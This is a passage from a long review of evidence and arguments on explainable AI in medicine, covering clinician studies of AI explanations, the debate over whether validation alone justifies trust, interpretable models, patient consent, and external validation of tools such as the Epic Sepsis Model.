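*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's diagnosis. In a later phase, they saw the same images with an explanation that named the visual signs dermatologists use and marked where those signs appeared. With explanations, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

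Since all the dermatologists saw the unexplained advice first, part of the gain could come from seeing the same images a second time. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. The dermatologists could also have improved by deferring more to the classifier, whose balanced accuracy on its main test set was 86.5%, higher than theirs in either phase. They did disagree with it slightly less often once they had explanations, in 95 of 753 cases instead of 109. The average gain therefore does not show that they had become better at recognising the classifier's mistakes.

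*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map added. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the further increase with the heat map was not statistically significant.

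Ud Din and colleagues systematically reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, they class 23 as positive. That count overstates how often explanations helped, because it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. The studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and only eight had a low risk of bias.

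Three of those eight studies are most directly about diagnosis. One is the study of neurosurgeons. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, and their diagnoses got worse as the explanations they received became more detailed. In the third, 45 physicians in a working emergency department received AI predictions with heat maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. The other five studies mainly concerned understanding, satisfaction or perceived usefulness, and the 118 participants in the largest were not medical experts.

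Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two studies that found protection tested tools designed to make uncritical acceptance harder. One tool added deliberate friction, and the other presented contrasting explanations.

### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

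Language models can give reasons for a diagnosis, while heat maps show only which parts of an image influenced the model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons help. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

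Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, and its confidence interval is 0.3 to 14.2 points.

But GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (right in 80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). Radiologists who copied every answer would have scored five percentage points higher with the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage. When they instead kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. They point out that this check also removes the cases in which the format mattered most.

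They also measured how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's:

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis, because radiologists in those two groups accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often. These two groups differed clearly only when the diagnosis was right and the explanation was wrong. In those cases the faulty reasoning may have persuaded radiologists to accept a correct answer, which is not the purpose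 of an explanation. Each figure rests on a few cases, and the cases were not the same in every group, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The result for ranked lists matters for Curiosity, which produces a list of diseases with a risk for each when used for diagnosis. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list usually chose that wrong diagnosis anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

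### Experts, beginners and the order of events

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports two experiments on skin disease, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, and the physicians listed possible diagnoses. Both groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or an explanation from a language model.

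In a study of physicians and lay people, the physicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). Every kind of explanation made the lay people more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations made lay people more confident even when the AI was wrong, and lay people often found vague reasons more convincing. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The lead author, Orson Xu, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

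People relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. A hospital could therefore ask clinicians to record a first impression before the software shows them anything. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and did little if they came later. The findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which is harmful unless the advice is mostly right. Asking for a first impression protects against bad advice but loses some of the benefit of good advice, so it makes most sense for a model that is new to a hospital or known to fail for certain patients.

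### When clinicians ignore good advice

Clinicians also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking 125 participants from 10 countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions and in random order: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The study later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the AI's advice was correct for 80% of the scans.

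Rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as without AI. That figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so if the prediction alone helped, it overstates the annotations' effect. Reading times were not significantly shorter.

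Readers may have rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice partly because there was more correct advice to reject. If an AI is right on 80% of 50 scans, it makes 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. A reader who rejects 10% of the correct predictions and accepts 30% of the wrong ones makes four mistakes of the first kind and three of the second. With a less accurate AI, accepting bad advice could easily become the larger problem.

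Annotations on a scan also let a clinician check the AI's conclusion directly, which explanations of a risk estimate usually don't. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and decide whether there is blood, but a clinician who confirms that the listed diagnoses are in the record still doesn't know whether the predicted cancer risk is right.

### Experiments with health-record predictions

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing explanations of a health-record model. The model recommends insulin doses from the records of hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The main dataset covered 1,275 patients, so this is not a population-scale model. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart, first without AI, then with the recommended dose,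 and finally with the dose and an explanation of which record entries, and which combinations of entries, had influenced it. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Results with AI plus an explanation differed statistically significantly from those with no AI, but not from those with AI alone, so the experiment does not establish that the explanations improved doses. Eight clinicians may also have been too few to detect a real benefit, and because the order was fixed, practice may have contributed to the trend. Junior clinicians gained the most. Senior clinicians became more confident, although their accuracy barely changed.

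He and colleagues then tested bad explanations on ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, they shuffled the entries and their scores to make the explanations medically implausible. The benefit of the AI, measured by accuracy and confidence together, shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. So clinicians do read explanations, and bad ones can worsen decisions that the prediction alone would have improved. Developers therefore have a reason to make explanations medically sensible, and He and colleagues had specialists adjust the software until its explanations agreed with medical knowledge. But these adjustments can also make a faulty model look sensible, which is dangerous if clinicians judge the model by its explanations.

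*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how readily clinicians accept explained predictions. The study's models used clinical data, laboratory tests and chest X-ray findings to predict whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Ten clinicians each reviewed ten real cases with three kinds of explanation. They knew that some of the predictions were wrong, and half were. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, so even if they accepted every correct one, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

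Those figures need some qualification. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which could have built their trust. Because every case came with explanations, nobody can tell whether clinicians would have accepted fewer mistakes without them.

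*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested recommendations with and without explanations. 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients before surgery, then saw a recommendation and decided again. They accepted the advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores. However, the experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra acceptance would have helped patients.

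Even a prediction that clinicians take seriously may change few decisions. When UK general practitioners saw estimates from QCancer, a cancer risk calculator, they became more or less inclined to refer the patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. The changed decisions were closer to clinical guidelines.

No published experiment appears to have compared clinicians' decisions with and without explanations for a model like Curiosity or Delphi-2M. Such an experiment would be harder to design than one with images. A biopsy can show whether a dermatologist correctly diagnosed a melanoma. But if a model estimates that a patient has a 12.5% risk of COPD within two years, whether that patient develops COPD does not show whether the estimate was right. Researchers would have to assess clinicians' decisions, such as whether they ordered lung function tests for the patients who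 needed them, and would need many patients to detect a difference.

### What clinicians like

Explanations have clearer effects on clinicians' trust in AI than on the accuracy of their decisions. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI in 16 scenarios. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on the ratings, compared with 0.10 for the AI's stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) mattered about as much as explainability. The participants were judging descriptions of AI, and the comparison depends on how much the stated accuracy varied between scenarios. Even so, the results suggest that adding explanations could increase trust more than improving the model would.

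Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found a similar gap between trust and performance. In their experiment, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 lung cases using a chatbot that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The practitioners trusted highlighted text most, while decision trees took the least mental effort and flowcharts took the most time. The AI's reliability had a significant effect on accuracy, but the explanation format did not. Accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so the cases may have been too easy to reveal a difference between formats. The experiment also can't show whether explanations helped, because every format included one.

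Clinicians' own judgement of an explanation is a poor guide to its value. In one of the low-bias studies that Ud Din and colleagues review, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity, but no two who rated explanations of the same cases reached even moderate agreement. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues stress in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* how much clinicians differ in trust, reliance and performance when using AI to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images. A hospital that chooses an explanation format by asking a few doctors which one they like may therefore choose one that doesn't suit their colleagues or patients.

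Patients may want different kinds of explanation from clinicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients rated how satisfied they were with different types of explanation. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group was more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual ones. The ratings don't show how well either group understood the explanations.

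### What clinicians ask for

Interviews suggest that many clinicians have more practical concerns than how a model works. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output, whether it was relevant to their patient and what to do next. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support when they were unsure about the AI or when it made an error.

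In other interviews, clinicians wanted some technical information, though mostly about the model as a whole. Those in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) wanted to know a model's background as well as its predictions and explanations. The simplicity of importance scores, which developers often praise, could make the scores seem unbelievable to them. Some worried about taking responsibility for a decision even if they trusted the AI.

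The cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* were more enthusiastic about SHAP charts, although one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. They asked for normal ranges beside the measurements, which would help them interpret the patient's results regardless of how the model used them. Many liked the charts because the highlighted factors matched their clinical experience. One said a blood marker of heart strain was what they "would have guessed at first glance". Comparing the factors with their own experience is a weak check on a model, although it is a natural way to check a colleague's reasoning.

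Legal risk also affects what doctors want from AI. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors can protect themselves against negligence claims by ordering extra tests or referring patients to specialists. A doctor might therefore want an explanation both to make a decision and to justify it in the patient's record. An explanation could help justify the decision without making the diagnosis more accurate.

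Useful guidance on a 12.5% risk of COPD might cover which patients the model has been tested on, whether a risk of this size justifies a lung function test, and what a low estimate does not rule out. A developer could provide this without explaining how the model arrived at 12.5%. Researchers have rarely tested whether such guidance leads to better decisions than a list of influential factors. The blood-product experiment came close by comparing a clinical explanation with SHAP scores, but it did not measure whether the doctors' decisions improved.

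## Is an explanation necessary for justified trust?

Explanation software can misrepresent how a model reached its output, and experiments have not shown that it reliably improves clinicians' decisions. Some philosophers and physicians conclude that hospitals should ask only whether a model works. Others argue that clinicians and patients also need reasons for a model's output, even if explanations don't improve decisions on average.

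Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that trust between people involves motives, which software lacks. The debate is therefore about when a clinician is justified in relying on a model's output. Holm contrasts two answers. On the "Validation View", the clinician is justified if the model has passed the kind of tests required for drugs and devices. On the "Explanation View", the clinician also needs an explanation of why the model produced this output.

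### Reliability without explanation

The best-known argument for relying on tests alone comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who compared AI with the rest of medicine in 2019. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) breaks the comparison into three parts. Trials link a drug to a benefit, the link often doesn't rest on a theory, and in many cases nobody knows how the drug produces its effect. The same is true of an AI model and its predictions. Doctors manage the risk by prescribing drugs that have passed randomised trials, which allocate patients to treatments by chance. They prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked. If that was reasonable, it should also be reasonable to use an unexplained model that has passed equally strict tests.

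Medicine has also often accepted explanations that sounded right but were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this belief was false.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis, computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their example, an imaginary system calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable. Four things can show that it is: developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data, the results do not depend on quirks of the model, similar methods have a record of success, and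 experts have scrutinised the system.

Durán and Jongsma also object to explanations themselves. Suppose a program P explains a model A by producing a heat map. A clinician who believes the heat map is trusting P, which is another opaque algorithm, so P would need explaining too, and so on. In practice, researchers can stop this regress by testing P, for example with a deletion test. But they then trust P because of its test results, which is the standard Durán and Jongsma wanted to apply to A.

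*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) warns that explanations can give clinicians "ersatz understanding". A simplified copy used to explain a model cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. A clinician who follows the explanation may therefore feel that they understand the model when they understand only the copy. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) also advises against requiring explainability, and recommends rigorous validation on both internal and external data.

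*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) replies that an approximation can still teach users how a model behaves, improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Sune Holm makes a similar point with the ideal gas law, which simplifies real gases but explains much of their behaviour. The comparison is fair if the approximation is good, but physicists know when the gas law fails and by roughly how much, while nobody has measured the error in an explanation of the risk Curiosity predicts for an individual patient. The claim about accuracy also needs better evidence, because experimental results so far are mixed.

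Reliability requires more than a high score, as Durán (2025) shows in *Beyond transparency* with an example from outside medicine. Two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from everyone else. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán argues that the output still doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because no established theory of crime supports inferring criminality from a face. Durán therefore requires sound scientific practice and acceptance by the relevant experts in addition to technical performance.

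Reliabilism also has a long-standing difficulty in deciding which process's reliability matters. Suppose a model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, but for only 25 of the 50 who have had an organ transplant. A result for a transplant patient then comes from a process that is right 90% or 50% of the time, depending on whether the clinician describes the process as diagnosing all patients or only transplant patients. Both descriptions are true, but the clinician should act on the 50% figure. Testing can supply that figure only if someone examined transplant patients separately, and there will always be narrower groups that nobody examined.

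### How far a model resembles a drug

A trial of aspirin tests one fixed molecule. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A developer can prevent this by locking the model's parameters. But each new version is then in effect a new drug, so a successful trial of Curiosity's first version would not establish that the second is safe.

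A locked model can also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly links a patient's postcode to severe cancer because a toxic factory is nearby. Five years later the factory has closed, so the model now overestimates the severity of cancer there, and some patients have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial would reveal this overtreatment.

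Drugs can lose their effect too, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant. But doctors know that antibiotics act on bacteria, so laboratories can test for resistance. If nobody knows that a model relies on the postcode, nobody has a reason to recheck the model when the factory closes. Explanations are therefore useful even to someone who cares only about reliability, because they can show which changes to watch for.

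Ratti and Zuchowski think the drug analogy works if it compares how drugs and models are tested, rather than the molecule and the software. A molecule is not a treatment by itself. Drug development establishes that it helps certain patients at a particular dose and schedule, for a particular outcome, and the evidence weakens further from those conditions. Developers would have to establish similar limits for a model, including who can use it, what equipment and data it needs, and how well it performs for different groups of patients. A hospital could then compare its own conditions with those tested.

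This answers much of the objection about changing settings, but it means the analogy with drugs requires a lot of evidence. A drug usually has a few approved uses. Waxler and colleagues tested Curiosity on 78 tasks, and it can predict many more events. By the standard for drugs, each use would need its own evidence, so success in predicting readmissions would not justify relying on its estimates of pancreatic cancer.

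The evidence would also have to compare what happens to patients with and without the model, as drug trials do with and without the drug. An AUROC does not make this comparison. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, observed that most studies of medical AI looked back at old data, took place outside clinics and used stand-ins for the outcomes that matter to patients. Only a handful of randomised trials existed then. Health-record models are in a similar position now, since Curiosity's developers still list prospective studies as future work. Even if the analogy with drugs were perfect, it would not yet justify relying on Curiosity for patient care.

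Babic and colleagues add that doctors rarely examine the evidence for a drug themselves. Many know little about the trials, but they know that the regulator approved the drug and that other experts keep scrutinising it. Doctors could trust medical AI in the same way if independent experts had examined the model. Few outsiders can examine Curiosity, because Epic limits access to the training data.

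Véliz and colleagues also mention that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on people. Developers can often build a model that is easier to understand, which chemists could not have done with aspirin.

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. An interpretable model has a formula that a person can follow, such as a short set of rules or a weighted sum. Rudin holds that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", as Sune Holm quotes her, because they misrepresent how the model reaches its output. An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot misrepresent the model, and Durán and Jongsma's regress cannot start.

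Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, compares this strategy with post hoc explanation and reliabilism and finds it the most promising. Grote argues that opacity matters because it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients and harder for clinicians to use the model well.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, so using them would mean more missed diagnoses. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. That matters because an accurate model does no good if clinicians ignore it. But clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them, and a hospital might do better to train its staff than to buy a less accurate model.

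How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. Babic and colleagues expect the loss to be large for images and genetic sequences. Citing Rudin, they accept that complex models may have little advantage when the data are structured and each item has a clear meaning. Health records only partly fit this description. Each code has a meaning, but one patient may have thousands of codes, and their order matters.

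Waxler and colleagues found that Curiosity predicted readmission within 30 days better than the best model trained specifically for the task, with an AUROC of 0.770 against 0.717. However, the specialised models did better for patients treated for high cholesterol.

Those wins do not show that readable models can beat Curiosity, because most of the competing models were not readable. Waxler and colleagues trained three types: linear or logistic regression, XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees) and transformers. Only regression gives a formula that a person can follow, and even that is difficult with thousands of weights. Their charts show only the best of the three for each task, which may have been a black box. They also did not include the type of model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, which has a separate curve for each factor and would have been a better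 test of Rudin's claim. How much accuracy readable models lose therefore remains uncertain for most predictions from health records. The loss is not always large, since a single blood test predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did.

Another drawback of readable models is that someone has to choose the factors for each condition, inspect the result and correct it. A hospital can do this for readmissions or pneumonia, but hardly for more than 1,000 diseases. It could reasonably build readable models for a few important decisions and use a broad model for the rest.

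Babic and colleagues, who otherwise defend black boxes, give an example in which readability should come before accuracy. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, the patients who don't get one should be able to know the rule in advance. Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair. By the same reasoning, the tool that selected patients for extra care should have been readable, although a readable formula for predicting costs would still have disadvantaged Black patients.

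### What patients need in order to consent or object

Sune Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that clinician and patient are supposed to make together in light of the patient's values. The example, from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, is an AI that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the AI is accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Bjerring and Busch also argue that if AI becomes more reliable than doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation, other things being equal, to follow it. The doctor would then have to recommend the operation without being able to explain why.

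Durán and Jongsma think a lack of choice, rather than opacity, threatens patients' autonomy. They want the system to rank several suitable treatments, and the system or the doctor to explain the risks of each. This would give the woman much of what she needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has a 92% chance of surviving ten years if surgeons remove both breasts and a 90% chance with a smaller operation. She can weigh those two percentage points against keeping her breasts without knowing how the AI calculated them, provided the figures are sound.

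But she also needs to know what criteria the AI uses to choose the best treatment. Véliz and colleagues warn that a recommendation can contain hidden judgements about pain, length of life and bodily integrity. If the AI ranks treatments by survival alone, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain should know that. A developer can disclose what the system was built to maximise without explaining individual outputs.

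Curiosity and Delphi-2M estimate risks but don't recommend treatments, which leaves more of the treatment decision to doctor and patient. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this with an algorithm that warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to be safe, and both may be justified in believing the warning. A complete explanation of the warning would not show which of them is right about the treatment.

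*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, 2025) lists 11 questions that a patient might reasonably ask about a diagnosis made with AI. Only one is a direct request for an explanation of the AI's advice. Others concern how good the AI is, what information it uses, whether it is racially biased, who developed it, and why the doctor followed it. Explanation software answers few of these. The patient needs results from tests of the AI, information about its developer, and the doctor's own reasons.

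It is especially hard for a model to answer a patient who asks why she has disease X when her neighbour has the same symptoms and was told it was Y. Doctors usually reach a diagnosis by comparing possible causes, so they can say what counted against Y. Ploug and Holm argue that AI explanations often leave this out. Curiosity's list of possible diseases goes a little further by showing a lower risk for Y than for X, but it does not include the reasons. Ploug and Holm also complain that most explanations describe a model in general rather than the individual case. This is overstated, because SHAP and LIME score how much each feature contributed to an individual prediction.

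A patient who thinks a diagnosis is wrong may want the power to contest it more than an explanation of it, but an explanation can help her contest it. If the software lists a test result as influential and she knows she never had the test, either her record or the explanation is wrong. Without the explanation, she and her doctor might have to go through years of entries to find an error in the record.

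Ploug and Holm suggest that some patients should have a right to a second opinion, which doesn't require an explanation of the model. The second opinion has to be independent. If the doctor at the second hospital looks at the same model's output first, the two opinions may agree because they share a mistake.

### Doctors' reasons and models' reasons

Defenders of black boxes ask why software should meet a standard that doctors do not. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without knowing why, and the reasons given later may be rationalisations. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. They add that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still responsible for mistakes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a faulty scan often looks wrong to a radiologist, while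 an incorrect risk estimate looks no different from a correct one.

The comparison with doctors also leaves out what happens after they give their reasons. A patient can ask what else the doctor considered and what would change the diagnosis. If the doctor says that a normal scan would rule out a tumour and the scan is normal, the patient can hold the doctor to that. A doctor can also consider information missing from the record, and must answer for the decision. Attribution scores allow none of this, and neither does a chatbot that can only guess how the model produced the number.

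Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request a model's outputs for altered inputs, which could build trust better than a post hoc explanation. Users could run the model on the same patient a thousand times, changing one fact each time. No doctor could repeat a judgment that often without remembering the earlier answers. Delphi-2M always gives the same risk for the same history, so any difference must come from the changed fact. Such tests show what the model responds to, but a clinician still has to judge whether the response makes medical sense.

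*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) describes a chain in which patients trust physicians and physicians trust the AI, and warns that opaque models may erode this trust. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), a reply to Véliz and other critics, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians who use AI responsibly must be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure. Physicians should also understand the input data and their quality, and notice if their own skills are declining, but they need not become programmers. A family doctor using the first version of Curiosity would have to know that it received no clinical notes or vital signs. The doctor could then tell a patient what the estimate leaves out, even if nobody can explain the estimate.

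### Explaining an output and explaining how a model was made

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "explanation" for two different things. One is an explanation of an output, such as why a patient's predicted risk of COPD is 12.5% and not 5%. The other is an explanation of how the model was made, including what data it was trained on, what it predicts, and how well it performed on which patients. Developers can provide the second even when nobody can provide the first, and outsiders with access to the data can check it.

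Ratti and Zuchowski give an example of how much such information can reveal. In 2020, researchers reported that an AI could identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in genetic data, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Other researchers refuted the finding in 2023 by examining the data. Databases of microbial genomes are contaminated with human DNA, so sequences that seemed to come from microbes were really human. Some of the microbes the AI relied on had never been found in people and live in extreme environments. Refuting the finding required knowledge of genetics and of the data, but not an explanation of how the AI classified any one patient.

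They take a similar view of the asthma fault in the pneumonia models. Proper documentation would have stated that the deaths in the data occurred under usual care. That alone should have stopped anyone from using the models to decide who could safely go home, and it would also have covered any other group whose treatment masked their risk. But someone has to realise that usual care matters for the intended use, and in that project the researchers noticed it through a readable rule about asthma. Ratti and Zuchowski accept a limited role of this kind for explanation software. It cannot show that a model works, but developers can use it to expose shortcuts before any clinician sees an output.

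*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction makes sense because a clinician who makes the final decision can consider information the model lacked and answer the patient's questions. If software cancelled a scan by itself because the predicted risk was low, nobody would have considered that missing information, and the patient would have no one to ask about the decision.

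## How is a model tested before use when its reasons are unknown?

Relying on an unexplained model is justified only as far as tests have shown it to be reliable. A high AUROC on the developer's own data is weak evidence of reliability, because a recording artefact can raise the score as much as a real sign of disease can. To tell the two apart, testers change something the artefact depends on, such as the hospital, the year or the moment of the prediction, and check whether the model is still accurate.

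### From held-out patients to live ones

Developers first test the model on held-out patients, whose records they kept out of training. External validation tests the finished model on patients from places or periods outside its training data. In a subgroup audit, testers measure accuracy separately for groups such as women, the very old or people who rarely see a doctor. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on its current patients but hides the output from the staff who treat them.

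| Test | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out patients | The model has memorised its training patients | Artefacts common to all patients from the same source |
| Later period | The model depends on codes, treatments or epidemics that have changed | Habits of the hospital that have stayed the same |
| Other hospitals or countries | The model depends on how one place records or delivers care | Habits that both places share |
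| Subgroups | A good average hides poor results for some patients | Problems in groups that are very small or that nobody thought to examine |
| Silent trial | Data arrive late or not at all, or there are too many alerts | How clinicians will react to the output |

The tests get more expensive further down the table, and many hospitals have skipped the later ones. The history of one widely used model shows what those hospitals can miss.

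### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop sepsis. Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 20 minutes, the model used the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. It was a logistic regression, which a person can in principle follow, but it was proprietary.

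Epic's documentation for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation, based on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and its specificity was 83%. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter, adds that the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients, with a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

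Epic may not have miscalculated. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and calls Epic's definition, based on billing codes alone, "imprecise". A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not when it began, so a test that uses only the code cannot distinguish an early warning from a late one.

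Later studies elsewhere confirmed that the model was weaker than Epic's figures suggested. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but results varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. By contrast, Epic's model of unplanned readmissions performed almost as well as the company had reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 compared with Epic's 0.73.

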